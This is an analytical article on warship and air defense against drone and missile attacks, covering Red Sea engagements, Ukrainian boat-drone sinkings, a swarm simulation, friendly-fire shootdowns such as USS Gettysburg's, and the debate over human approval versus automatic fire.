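Crews also learned to recognize warning signs. Miguez told *60 Minutes* that when his ships first arrived, they would detect a surveillance drone and face a missile attack 5 or 10 minutes later. His officers concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to locate their targets. A crew that spots such a drone can clear the decks and prepare its weapons several minutes before a launch, which saves time afterward.

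Other changes improved the radar picture. Airborne sand, temperature and time of day affect Aegis, and false tracks can look like objects approaching the ship at 780 knots. *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* (Fabey) describes how sailors can adjust the system to filter out false tracks, with help from analysts ashore. In the six to nine hours before the Houthis attacked USS Stockdale in November 2024, its crew used the analysts' advice at least three times to adjust the radar and their tactics.

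The Navy took about 40 days to analyze the data from its first Red Sea engagement, but by January 2025 it could do such an analysis in about 48 hours. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands the Navy's surface forces, said these reviews sometimes found software problems, and specialists then flew out to the ship. Other reviews showed that sailors needed more practice in pressing the right buttons for a given situation. The Navy put the lessons into a regularly updated "Red Sea Syllabus" for crews about to deploy.

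Better filtering also carries a risk. The former destroyer captain warned that sailors who dismiss false tracks all day may eventually dismiss a real missile.

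## Can boat drones swamp a warship's defenses?

Boat drones have overwhelmed the defenses of several Russian warships. A boat drone is a small, fast, uncrewed boat that an operator steers by video into a ship's hull, where its explosives detonate. Ukraine sank three ships with these drones within five weeks in early 2024, and another in a Libyan port in November 2026. In most of these attacks the crew was shooting before the boats hit, so slow approval to fire probably wasn't the main problem. More likely, the crews saw the boats late and had guns that were bad at hitting them.

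### Seeing and hitting a low boat

Ukraine's Magura V5 is 5.5 meters long and can carry up to 320 kilograms, according to Euromaidan Press' *Intel chief*. If half a meter of it shows above the water, a ship's radar 15 meters up could detect it about 19 kilometers away, by the radar horizon formula. At 40 knots, or 74 kilometers per hour, the boat would need 15 minutes to reach the ship, so the curve of the Earth alone can't explain why crews get so little warning.

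The bigger obstacle is sea clutter, the radar echoes from waves. A small boat's echo can be weaker than the echoes around it, and wave crests keep hiding the boat. Filtering out the wave echoes may remove the boat's echo too. Darkness hides the boat from lookouts. A crew may therefore not notice a boat drone until it is within a few kilometers.

A boat drone is also hard to hit. At a range of 1 kilometer, a vertical aiming error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, puts a shot a meter too high or too low. That is twice the height of the visible hull, and the ship's rolling makes aiming harder. Footage of one Ukrainian attack shows shells hitting the water while the boats keep coming, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operator reveals details*. CNN watched a boat of the same type make tight turns at speed on autopilot.

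Each gun also covers only part of the horizon, because the ship's structure blocks the rest. A gun mounted high may not be able to point low enough to hit a boat alongside. If several boats attack from the same side, the guns on the other side cannot fire at them.

### How long a crew has

At 40 knots, a boat covers about 21 meters a second. If a warship's crew first sees it at 3 kilometers and has to stop it at least 200 meters away, they have 136 seconds, more than many of the warship crews in the Red Sea had against ballistic missiles.

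The gun may run out of time before the officer who approves its fire does. Suppose several boats approach a warship together on a side covered by one gun. The gun can hit boats within 1,500 meters and needs 30 seconds of firing to stop each one. The officer takes 15 seconds to approve each target and can start before the boats come within range. The range and both times are invented.

| Boats first seen at | Time until they are 200 m away | Boats stopped, with approval | Boats stopped, with automatic fire |
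|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 39 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 km | 63 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 2 km | 87 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| 3 km | 136 seconds | 2 | 2 |

Automatic fire stops one more boat than fire that needs human approval if the crew detects the boats inside gun range, and no more if the crew detects them earlier. In every row, at least four of the six boats get through. A gun that needed 15 seconds per boat would stop four of them from 2 kilometers out, even if a person had to approve each target.

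### Three ships in five weeks

Magura boats attacked the 500-tonne missile corvette Ivanovets at Lake Donuzlav, an inlet in Crimea, on the night of January 31, 2024. One of the pilots told CNN that ten boats took part and six hit, according to UNN's *Destruction of the Ivanivets missile boat*. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, also reported six hits. A Russian Telegram channel reported three and wrote that the ship sank "while repelling a night attack," according to TWZ's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat Attack* (2024).

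The crew had reason to expect such an attack. Naval expert Sidharth Kaushal thinks Ivanovets was probably on patrol against saboteurs or naval drones, according to RUSI's *A Russian ship sunk last week was taken out* (2024). The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Sinks Another Russian Warship Using Drone Boats* describes the boats approaching under fire, then a massive blast that may have come from the ship's own ammunition.

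The crew fired machine guns at close range, but the main anti-aircraft guns did not seem to be in action, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine uses satellite-guided naval drone to hit and destroy Russian missile corvette*. A slow decision could explain this, if nobody ordered the guns to fire in time. The guns may instead have been unmanned, out of order or unable to point at the boats. The Ukrainian pilot gave a different explanation, that Russian warships carry weapons designed for fighting other ships.

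Two weeks later, Ukraine sank the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov. Plunkett (2024), writing for Janes, describes footage in which at least two boats detonate against the ship's port side, after which it lists heavily to port and sinks. Plunkett does not say when the crew noticed the boats or whether they fired. The Russian military blogger Rybar called the fleet "incompetent and unable to repel attacks," according to TWZ's *Ukrainian Drone Boats Sink Another Russian Navy Landing Ship*.

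Five Magura drone boats attacked the patrol ship Sergei Kotov, which was less than two years old, near the Kerch Strait on the night of March 4. TWZ's *Ukrainian Drone Boats Sink Russian Navy Patrol Ship* reports that the ship was hit on the stern and both sides and that witnesses heard five explosions. Video from a nearby vessel shows the ship firing, but if each explosion was a hit, the gunfire stopped none of the boats. The attack killed seven sailors and wounded six, according to Ukrainian figures in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 5, 2024* (2024).

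The boats were cheap compared with their targets. TWZ puts the price of each boat at tens of thousands to the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ten at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, about 3 percent of the $60 million to $70 million that RBC-Ukraine gives for Ivanovets.

### Russia adapts, and Ukraine follows

Less than two weeks after the Sergei Kotov sank, Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, ordered more heavy machine guns for the fleet's ships and daily drills against boat drones. This suggests that he blamed the ships' weapons and training.

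Russia also hunts the boats with helicopters. A helicopter's radar at 300 meters has a horizon of about 74 kilometers for a boat this low, so in calm water it might give a ship an hour's warning. But the helicopter has to be flying to help, and the one aboard Sergei Kotov sank with the ship.

Ukraine responded by putting anti-aircraft missiles on some of its boats. Its military intelligence agency said these boats shot down a Mi-8 helicopter on December 31, 2024, and two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. Aircraft that hunt the boats now have to keep their distance or risk being shot down.

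Ukraine has also attacked Russia's Be-12 patrol planes, destroying two in September 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Russian Patrol Boats and Maritime Patrol Aircraft* (2026), these planes are among the few Russian aircraft in the region that can find underwater drones, which Ukraine increasingly uses for its most important missions. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said that an underwater drone had hit a submarine in Novorossiysk, but Russia denied that the drone did any damage.

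Floating booms and moored barges protect some Russian harbors, but an attacker needs only one gap. In early September 2026, a drone boat got through the perimeter at Sochi and damaged the support ship Nefrit, according to The Maritime Executive's *30 Reported Injured in USV Attack on Port of Sochi* (2026).

Russia's biggest adaptation was to retreat. It moved most of its ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Boat drones still hit Novorossiysk and nearby Tuapse in September 2025, halting work at oil terminals, according to Militarnyi's *Strikes by Ukrainian Maritime Drones Paralyzed the Work of Oil Terminals* (2025). Ships in port are also easy targets for other weapons. Gossrow (2026) reports in *Long Neptune Strike* that Ukrainian cruise missiles heavily damaged several warships at Novorossiysk in September 2026.

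### Four boats stopped, and the ship still lost

On November 22, 2026, Ukraine sank the corvette Merkury in Benghazi, Libya. *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) relays an initial investigation, cited by the Associated Press, which found that the defenders destroyed at least four boats and two hit the ship. President Zelensky said Ukraine used seven boats in the operation, which also hit the cargo ship Angara. The two accounts agree if the seventh boat hit the Angara.

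Stopping four boats out of six was not enough. If a ship's defenses stop each boat with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n boats gets through is

pⁿ

If a ship has a two-thirds chance of stopping each of six attacking boats, it has only a 9 percent chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 98 percent chance of stopping each boat. Ukraine's air defense can let a few Shahed drones in a hundred through and still protect most of the country, but one or two boats may sink a ship.

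MarineLink's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Warship in Libyan Port* (2026) reports that Merkury was in port for fuel and supplies. A docked ship can't turn to bring more guns to bear. Satellite images show that the boats had to travel some way inside the harbor to reach it, so a boom across the entrance might have protected the ship better than faster permission to fire.

### The Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

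The Houthis used boat drones before Ukraine did. In January 2017, one hit the Saudi frigate Al Madinah and killed two sailors. In June 2024, another hit the cargo ship Tutor, which later sank. According to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026), Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses considers such boats especially useful against merchant ships, which are unarmed and probably lack effective defenses against drones.

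Merchant ships have been the main victims in the Gulf as well. On March 1, 2026, a boat drone hit the tanker MKD Vyom off Oman, killing one crew member and setting the engine room on fire. UKMTO (2026), Britain's maritime reporting agency, first relayed a report of an "unknown projectile" and later confirmed that it was an uncrewed boat. Days later, an apparent second boat drone hit the tanker Sonangol Namibe, anchored near an Iraqi port. Bryan-Low (2026) reported for Reuters that responsibility for both attacks was unclear, although a maritime security analyst blamed Iran for the second. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Burns in Arabian Gulf After Suspected Drone Boat Strike, One Dead* (2026) reports that boat drones are also suspected in an attack on two tankers off Basra that killed one person.

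The United States first used boat drones in combat in July, when three Corsairs struck an Iranian maintenance site for ships and submarines, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026). On November 29, American forces destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that they suspected of laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

No public report seems to describe a group of Iranian boat drones attacking an American warship, so the Gulf attacks are little help in judging saturation. Approval to fire might be slower there than in the Black Sea because fishing boats and other small craft use Gulf waters, and an officer would have to tell an attacking boat from a fast-moving fishing boat.

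### An early warning from a simulation

Students at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School studied a similar problem more than a decade before these sinkings. *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012) simulated an aerial drone attack on an American destroyer. *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016) called the result "uncomfortable reading."

In the scenario, a destroyer with the Aegis combat system sails toward a foreign port in good weather. Eight drones attack together at 250 kilometers per hour. Four home in on the ship's radar signals, and people on the shore and in a fishing boat steer the other four. Balbuena and colleagues ruled out missiles and the 5-inch gun, partly because firing them would endanger civilians nearby. They also assumed that the ship couldn't jam the drones. That left the ship with two Phalanx guns and six smaller guns.

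The simulation, a spreadsheet that they ran 500 times, worked in three steps:

1. The ship had a 40 percent chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 meters. It had a 50 percent chance of detecting any it had missed at 500 meters, and 60 percent at 250.
2. Each gun fired at detected drones in short cycles. A Phalanx had a 20 or 30 percent chance of a kill per cycle, depending on range, and the smaller guns 10 or 15 percent.
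3. Every drone that survived had a 90 percent chance of hitting the ship.

On average, 3.82 of the eight drones hit. With ten drones, the average rose to 5.4. Balbuena and colleagues then added defenses and estimated the cost of equipping all 62 destroyers for 12 years.

| Defenses | Average hits out of eight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing guns | 3.82 | none |
| More Phalanx guns | 2.50 | $816 million |
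| The above and jamming | 1.56 | $1.84 billion |
| The above and radar decoys | 1.12 | $2.86 billion |

Better guns helped more than better sensors, but when Balbuena and colleagues made the guns drastically better in the ten-drone case, hits leveled off at about 1.3. Undetected drones account for most of those remaining hits. Each drone has a 12 percent chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) of evading all three detection checks, so about 1.2 of the ten arrive unseen and 1.1 hit.

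The simulation includes no time for a person to decide whether to fire. A drone at that speed covers the last 1,000 meters in 14.4 seconds, so an approval that took 15 seconds would have come too late to shoot at any of the eight drones, and an average of 7.2 would have hit. Balbuena and colleagues note that Aegis can generate orders to fire automatically from preset criteria. Their results implicitly depend on that mode or on an order given in advance.

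American destroyers have done better in combat than in the simulation. In the Red Sea they used the missiles and 5-inch guns that the students had ruled out, often with minutes to spare, and no Houthi drone is known to have hit one. But the Houthis don't seem to have sent eight drones at one destroyer from all sides within seconds, so the scenario remains untested. The Black Sea sinkings resemble it more closely, because several attackers arrived together and crews relied on guns at short range. The boats there were less than a third as fast as the simulated drones, though, which gave the crews more time.

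### Automated guns

The most cost-effective improvement Balbuena and colleagues found was adding more Phalanx guns. A Phalanx can fire by itself, but a crew can assign its targets instead. The destroyer's 25-millimeter Mk 38 is less automated, and a sailor operates it from a console inside the ship, using a thermal camera to see in the dark and a laser to measure range. Both guns address the difficulties of aiming by hand from a rolling deck and, like Ukraine's turrets, can work with human approval.

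Lasers are a longer-term option. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School are developing AI to help shipboard lasers assess and target drones, according to the school's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers*. In a thesis at the school, Taylor (2021) proposed five strategies for using a laser against a swarm at sea. A laser doesn't run out of shells, but it has to hold its beam on each target long enough to damage it, so it must engage targets that arrive together one at a time.

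How much Russia's ships would have gained from firing automatically depends on how far away the boats were when the crews first saw them. If they were 2 or 3 kilometers away, the crews needed more and better guns. If they were 1 kilometer away, the seconds spent on approval could have kept the crews from stopping a boat or two. Neither navy seems to have published those distances.

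## Why do defenders shoot down their own side during mass attacks?

Defenders shoot at friendly aircraft mainly because they mistake them for hostile ones. During an attack, crews lose track of which aircraft are still in the air, their identification equipment fails, and they expect another missile. In the best-documented case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets in December 2024. Its captain decided to fire, and Navy investigators found that people in the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake. Human approval did not prevent it, but an automated system using the same faulty data might also have fired.

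### USS Gettysburg fires on two returning jets

Gettysburg directed air defense for the warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On December 21, 2024, the carrier's jets struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The group then defended itself for several hours, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. It shot down two cruise missiles and two one-way attack drones, according to an American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. At 15 seconds each, approving fire on all four would have taken one minute.

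The cruiser was poorly prepared to work with the carrier. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had been cut to two because the Navy was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return. Air Force Times (2025) reported that its captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised that some strike jets were reassigned to help defend against drones and missiles.

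Two systems should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Link 16, a data link over which aircraft report their position and identity, had failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF sometimes displayed outdated replies or failed to match them with tracks from another network, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Sailors had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know that the IFF wasn't working.

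The mistake then developed in a few steps:

1. The jets flew back toward the carrier while Gettysburg's combat information center was changing shifts and a helicopter was landing on the ship.
2. The crew reduced the ship's radar coverage for the landing. An airborne radar plane overhead had a radar fault at the same time.
3. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.
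4. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already December 22 in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was approaching the carrier to land. The two aviators saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit.
5. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind.
6. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

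The strike group's military lawyer was among the first to notice the error, after seeing friendly markings on a track that the crew had labeled a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who follows the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. People aboard Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

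Even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, because the two launches were only about a minute apart. The wording would also have mattered, since "hold fire", unlike "cease fire", covers missiles already in the air.

### The verdict on the captain

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team failed to help him regain a good one. They also criticized the crew for relying too much on what the ship's technology displayed.

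According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators also faulted the admiral in charge of the strike group, who they said should have prevented the second shot. They found that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That finding makes it hard to blame the Gettysburg incident on people being too slow. Several people could have corrected the mistake, but none intervened forcefully enough.

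U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists fewer causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Navy has declined to say whom it punished.

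The US Navy said the IFF problem also affected other ships. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system.

### Friendly replies that got stuck

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its investigation and relied partly on unnamed sources, so its details are less certain than the official findings.

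According to Eyer, Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before every launch and blocks the shot if the target returns the correct coded reply. That night, he says, faulty software held back some of those replies, some Link 16 position reports, and some reports from the sailors who analyze radar signals. If he is right, the ship's automatic safeguard against shooting down friendly jets failed because it depended on the same faulty software as the crew.

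Some people aboard recognized that the jet was friendly. Eyer says one operator received a friendly reply from it before the helicopter landing, but after the crew restored the radar, someone labeled the same jet a missile. Another operator recognized the jet's radar signals and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer, and saying it aloud might have worked. On the carrier, a woman said over the air-defense radio that the jet was friendly, but she didn't persist.

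### Why silence is weak evidence

IFF can show that an aircraft is friendly, but it can't show that one is hostile. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its equipment is broken or has the wrong codes, or because the ship's equipment loses the reply. Suppose there are F friendly aircraft and H hostile objects in the area, and each friendly reply reaches the crew with probability q. The expected share of silent tracks that are friendly is then about

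F(1 − q) / (F(1 − q) + H)

With ten friendly jets, two missiles and 99 percent of replies getting through, about 5 percent of the silent tracks are friendly. If only 70 percent of replies get through, 60 percent of the silent tracks are friendly. A crew that doesn't know so many replies are being lost will keep treating silence as strong evidence of a missile, even though a silent track is now more likely to be a friendly jet.

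The belief that every jet had landed made things worse because it amounts to setting F to zero. The formula then gives a zero chance that a silent track is friendly, however unreliable the IFF is. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a count of jets still in the air could have helped as much as a repaired IFF.

Firing orders can add to the danger. Eyer says the ships were ordered to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is close to "weapons free" status. Under this rule, a friendly jet becomes a permitted target if its IFF reply is lost.

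### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026 (still March 1 in Washington). All six people aboard ejected safely. In its first account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

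Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets, citing three people familiar with early reports (Ukrainska Pravda, *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait*, 2026). Many people had assumed that a ground battery fired. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the first account, since "air defenses" can include fighters.

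Video of one falling jet gives the newspaper's report some support. TWZ (2026) argues that the damage and the survival of all three crews suggest small missiles fired from behind. Heat-seeking missiles would also explain why the crews seem to have had no warning. But TWZ could not confirm the report, and *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still called it uncorroborated in June.

Nobody has publicly explained why the pilot would have fired. Both types of jet carry IFF, and Western pilots normally identify an aircraft by sight at close range if they can't do so another way, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The pilot presumably also knew that American jets were helping to defend Kuwait.

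Fear could have played a part. One of the newspaper's sources said Kuwaiti officials were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American service members at a port shortly before the shootdowns. Air Data News reports that the strike happened a day before them.

In a June interview on Iranian state television, three Iranian pilots claimed credit for the confusion. They said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait at less than 50 feet and bombed an American base, and that this led the Kuwaiti pilot to fire on the F-15Es. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft fits part of their story. But they dated the raid to March 1, the second day of the war, and the F-15Es went down on the morning of March 2 in Kuwait. The pilots also had an obvious reason to claim that their raid had caused the loss of three American jets.

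The United States and Kuwait don't seem to have published a final finding on the three losses. As of October 5, 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only CENTCOM's March statement about them.

### Cases with less evidence

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. Business Insider reported that a fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone. Germany's defense ministry said the crew had been unable to identify it as friendly. German press reports said the Americans had not told the European naval mission about the flight. That would make poor coordination a cause, but it isn't an official finding.

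Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksiy Mes, on August 26, 2024, while he was defending against an attack by more than 200 Russian missiles and drones. Ukraine's military said it lost contact with him as he approached another target. A Ukrainian lawmaker, Mariana Bezuhla, alleged that a Patriot battery had shot him down because units failed to coordinate. President Zelensky dismissed the air force commander a few days after the crash but did not confirm the allegation. Ukraine doesn't seem to have published a final cause, so the loss is not an established case of friendly fire.

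On December 25, 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack when something outside the aircraft damaged it. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Putin said that two Russian air-defense missiles had exploded about 10 meters from the plane.

Why the crew fired on the airliner is less clear. Putin mentioned Ukrainian drones in the area and technical failures in the air-defense system. According to a statement attributed to the battery's commander and published by the Azerbaijani news outlet Minval, his superiors ordered him by phone to fire in thick fog. If the statement is genuine, a person approved the shot without being able to see the target.

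A recent American loss may belong with these cases. An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Iran had just launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. CENTCOM has not said what the other aircraft's crew thought they were targeting, so the link to drone defense is still a guess.

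### Four causes

The table sorts the causes in the four cases where officials have acknowledged that defenders fired on a friendly or civilian aircraft.

| Case | Wrong identity | Broken equipment | Poor coordination | Fear of another attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg | Jets taken for cruise missiles | IFF, Link 16 and a radar plane | Yes, a main finding | Likely, after hours of attacks |
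| Kuwait | Yes, but unexplained | Unknown | Unknown | Reported by unnamed sources |
| Hessen | Friendly drone not recognized | Fault made the missiles miss | Reported in the press | Possible |
| Flight 8243 | Not explained publicly | Mentioned by Putin | Airliner near a drone attack | Possible |

Crews shoot down friendly aircraft because they mistake them for hostile ones, and the other causes make this mistake more likely. Broken equipment removes evidence that an aircraft is friendly. When coordination is poor, the crew doesn't expect a friendly aircraft in that place. Fear makes a crew willing to fire on less evidence.

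A crew can be right to lower its standard. Suppose it considers letting a missile hit the ship k times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet. If it wants to minimize the expected harm, it should fire whenever the chance that the track is hostile exceeds

1 / (1 + k)

A cruiser carries more than 300 people and a jet carries two. If k is 10 for that reason, the crew should fire at any track with more than a 9 percent chance of being a missile. In the earlier example with the faulty IFF, a silent track had a 40 percent chance of being a missile, so a crew that knew about the fault would still fire if it had no other information and no time to get any. Knowing about the fault helps mainly by prompting the crew to look for another way to identify the track.

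Mass attacks add time pressure to identification problems that exist even without them. In 1994, with no raid under way, two American F-15 pilots shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, according to The EurAsian Times. The pilots had queried the helicopters' IFF without success and had flown close enough to look at them, but mistook them for Iraqi gunships.

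### Does approval protect friendly aircraft?

Critics of per-target approval can point out that it existed in these cases and did not prevent them. Gettysburg's captain decided to fire on two jets, and both decisions were wrong. If the reports from Kuwait are right, one pilot fired three missiles at three friendly jets. Someone who believes that missiles are attacking is likely to see the next track as another missile, so the second decision is not the independent check that separate approval is supposed to provide.

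Human approval also seems to have failed under fairly good conditions for judgment. Gettysburg had an experienced captain, a full watch team and an admiral's staff who could overrule him. The group shot down four confirmed targets over several hours, far fewer than the dozens that supposedly make human approval impossible. If people misidentify jets under those conditions, they may do worse in a real saturation attack.

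Supporters of human approval can reply that a machine would have fired too. The jets appeared as "unknown", and an automatic system ordered to destroy anything not identified as friendly would have targeted all three. People held fire on the third, although the public accounts don't explain why. Automatic fire might also have shortened the minute between the first two launches, leaving less time for the radio call to take effect.

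During the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query got no reply. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software.

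Software might still have done better than Gettysburg's crew. A jet slowing to land on a carrier doesn't usually fly like a cruise missile, and a computer could compare a track's speed, height and route with what is typical of each. It could also count the jets that had taken off and not yet landed, or record that a track had returned a friendly reply before the radar lost it. But this depends on the right data reaching the computer, and Eyer's account suggests that much of that data did not.

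People can use evidence that never enters the computer, such as a shout across the room or a pilot's voice on the radio. This advantage was wasted on the night of the shootdown because the people with the evidence did not get through to those who could stop the firing. It also shrinks as attacks get faster and approval is reduced to clicking a button.

A second check helps mostly when its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose a machine and a person would each wrongly approve fire on 5 percent of friendly aircraft. If their errors are independent and both must agree before firing, they will attack only 0.25 percent. But if 2 percent of friendly aircraft also carry a false identity that fools both, the figure rises to about 2.2 percent, nearly nine times as high. A second person looking at the same faulty screen could not remove these shared errors, but a camera or a direct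 call to the aircraft could remove some of them.

### What record would settle it

The known cases include only failures, so they can't show which method is safer. Nobody publishes a list of the friendly aircraft that survived because an officer refused to fire. Mistaken attacks on friendly drones may also attract little attention, since they kill nobody.

According to Navy figures, its ships fired 220 missiles in the first 15 months of the Red Sea campaign. If that total includes the two Gettysburg fired toward American aircraft, the rate was about 1 in 110. Many of those fights may have involved no friendly aircraft near the target, so the risk was probably higher when jets were returning to a carrier.

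A useful record would cover every track that a crew or machine considered attacking, including those it spared. For each one, it would need to include:

- what the object really was, and what the crew and the software thought it was
- whether the software recommended firing, recorded before a person answered
- whether a person approved, refused or did not answer in time
- which identification systems were working
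- whether the defense fired, and whether a hostile target got through because it waited

The most useful number is how often people reject a wrong recommendation. If the software proposes attacking 20 friendly aircraft, human approval provides a lot of protection if crews stop 18 of the attacks, but little if they stop only two. Crews could protect every friendly aircraft by refusing every shot, so the record would also have to show how many real missiles and drones got through because crews were checking.

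Combat alone is unlikely to produce enough cases to show whether crews or automatic systems wrongly attack friendly aircraft more often. Suppose crews do so in 1 of 200 engagements and an automatic system does so in 1 of 100. A study would need roughly 4,700 engagements of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Both sets of engagements would also need to have similar numbers of friendly aircraft nearby and similar equipment faults.

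Replaying real fights in a simulator would be quicker. The Navy already sends data from its ships ashore for analysis, and it could run the December 22 data through Aegis in its automatic modes to see whether Aegis would have fired on one jet, three or none. Researchers could then replay the same night for trained crews who don't know how it ended, with the IFF working in some runs and broken in others. The crews would have to hear the radio calls as well as see the radar picture, because the calls were the main advantage people had over the machine.

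## Who wants automated engagement, and what do the rules allow?

The best-known calls for automatic fire against drone swarms come from senior American officers and Pentagon officials, and American policy already permits much of what they want. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a person to approve each target. It also exempts supervised automatic defenses against saturation attacks from the senior review required for most autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published one by early December.

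### A hundred separate decisions

General John Murray made the case while he led Army Futures Command, which plans the U.S. Army's modernization. Speaking of small drones that attack in changing formations while exchanging data, he said, "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that," according to The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*

In April 2021 he gave a more specific example, in which a hundred or more drones fly low and jam American sensors, so that the defenders detect them only at the last moment. He doubted that a person could work out which ones to engage first and then make 100 separate decisions, Breaking Defense reported.

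At 15 seconds each, 100 approvals take one operator 25 minutes, so five operators could finish in five minutes. If jamming hides the drones until 30 seconds before the crew must fire, each operator can approve only two, and the crew needs 50 operators. Murray's argument is therefore much stronger for drones that appear late than for large raids in general, and better sensors would weaken it.

His proposals were also more cautious than the quotation suggests. In the same interview, he raised the possibility that a machine could make the initial decision about which weapons to use and in what order. A person could still authorize the fire after a machine assigned the weapons. According to Warrior Maven, he accepted at a CSIS event that a human might have to make the first decision against a swarm.

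In the April speech, Murray went further and asked whether anyone needs to be in the loop at all when the target is an unmanned machine. He noted that the Patriot can already fire automatically, as can C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. He opposed automating lethal force against people. He also wanted lawmakers to debate the question soon, according to AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*.

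That distinction is hard to maintain in air defense because a person or system must first establish that the target is unmanned. Gettysburg's crew thought they were firing at missiles when they shot down a jet with two people aboard.

Murray might reply that machines identify targets better. He said the Army considered Cold War tank gunners ready for battle once they could tell friend from foe on flash cards 80 percent of the time, while experimental algorithms had reached about 98.8 percent. Neither figure comes from air defense, where the crew often has only a radar track and an unreliable IFF reply. In the Army's experiments, the algorithm only made a recommendation, and a soldier still pulled the trigger.

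### The sleeping base

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, would let an AI system fire by itself to defend a military base against drones. He described to Pirate Wires (2026) a night attack in which hundreds of drones descend on sleeping troops. No human could defend the base, he said, but an AI system could destroy the drones with a laser. On a podcast, he asked who could oppose a laser "that can take down drones autonomously," according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

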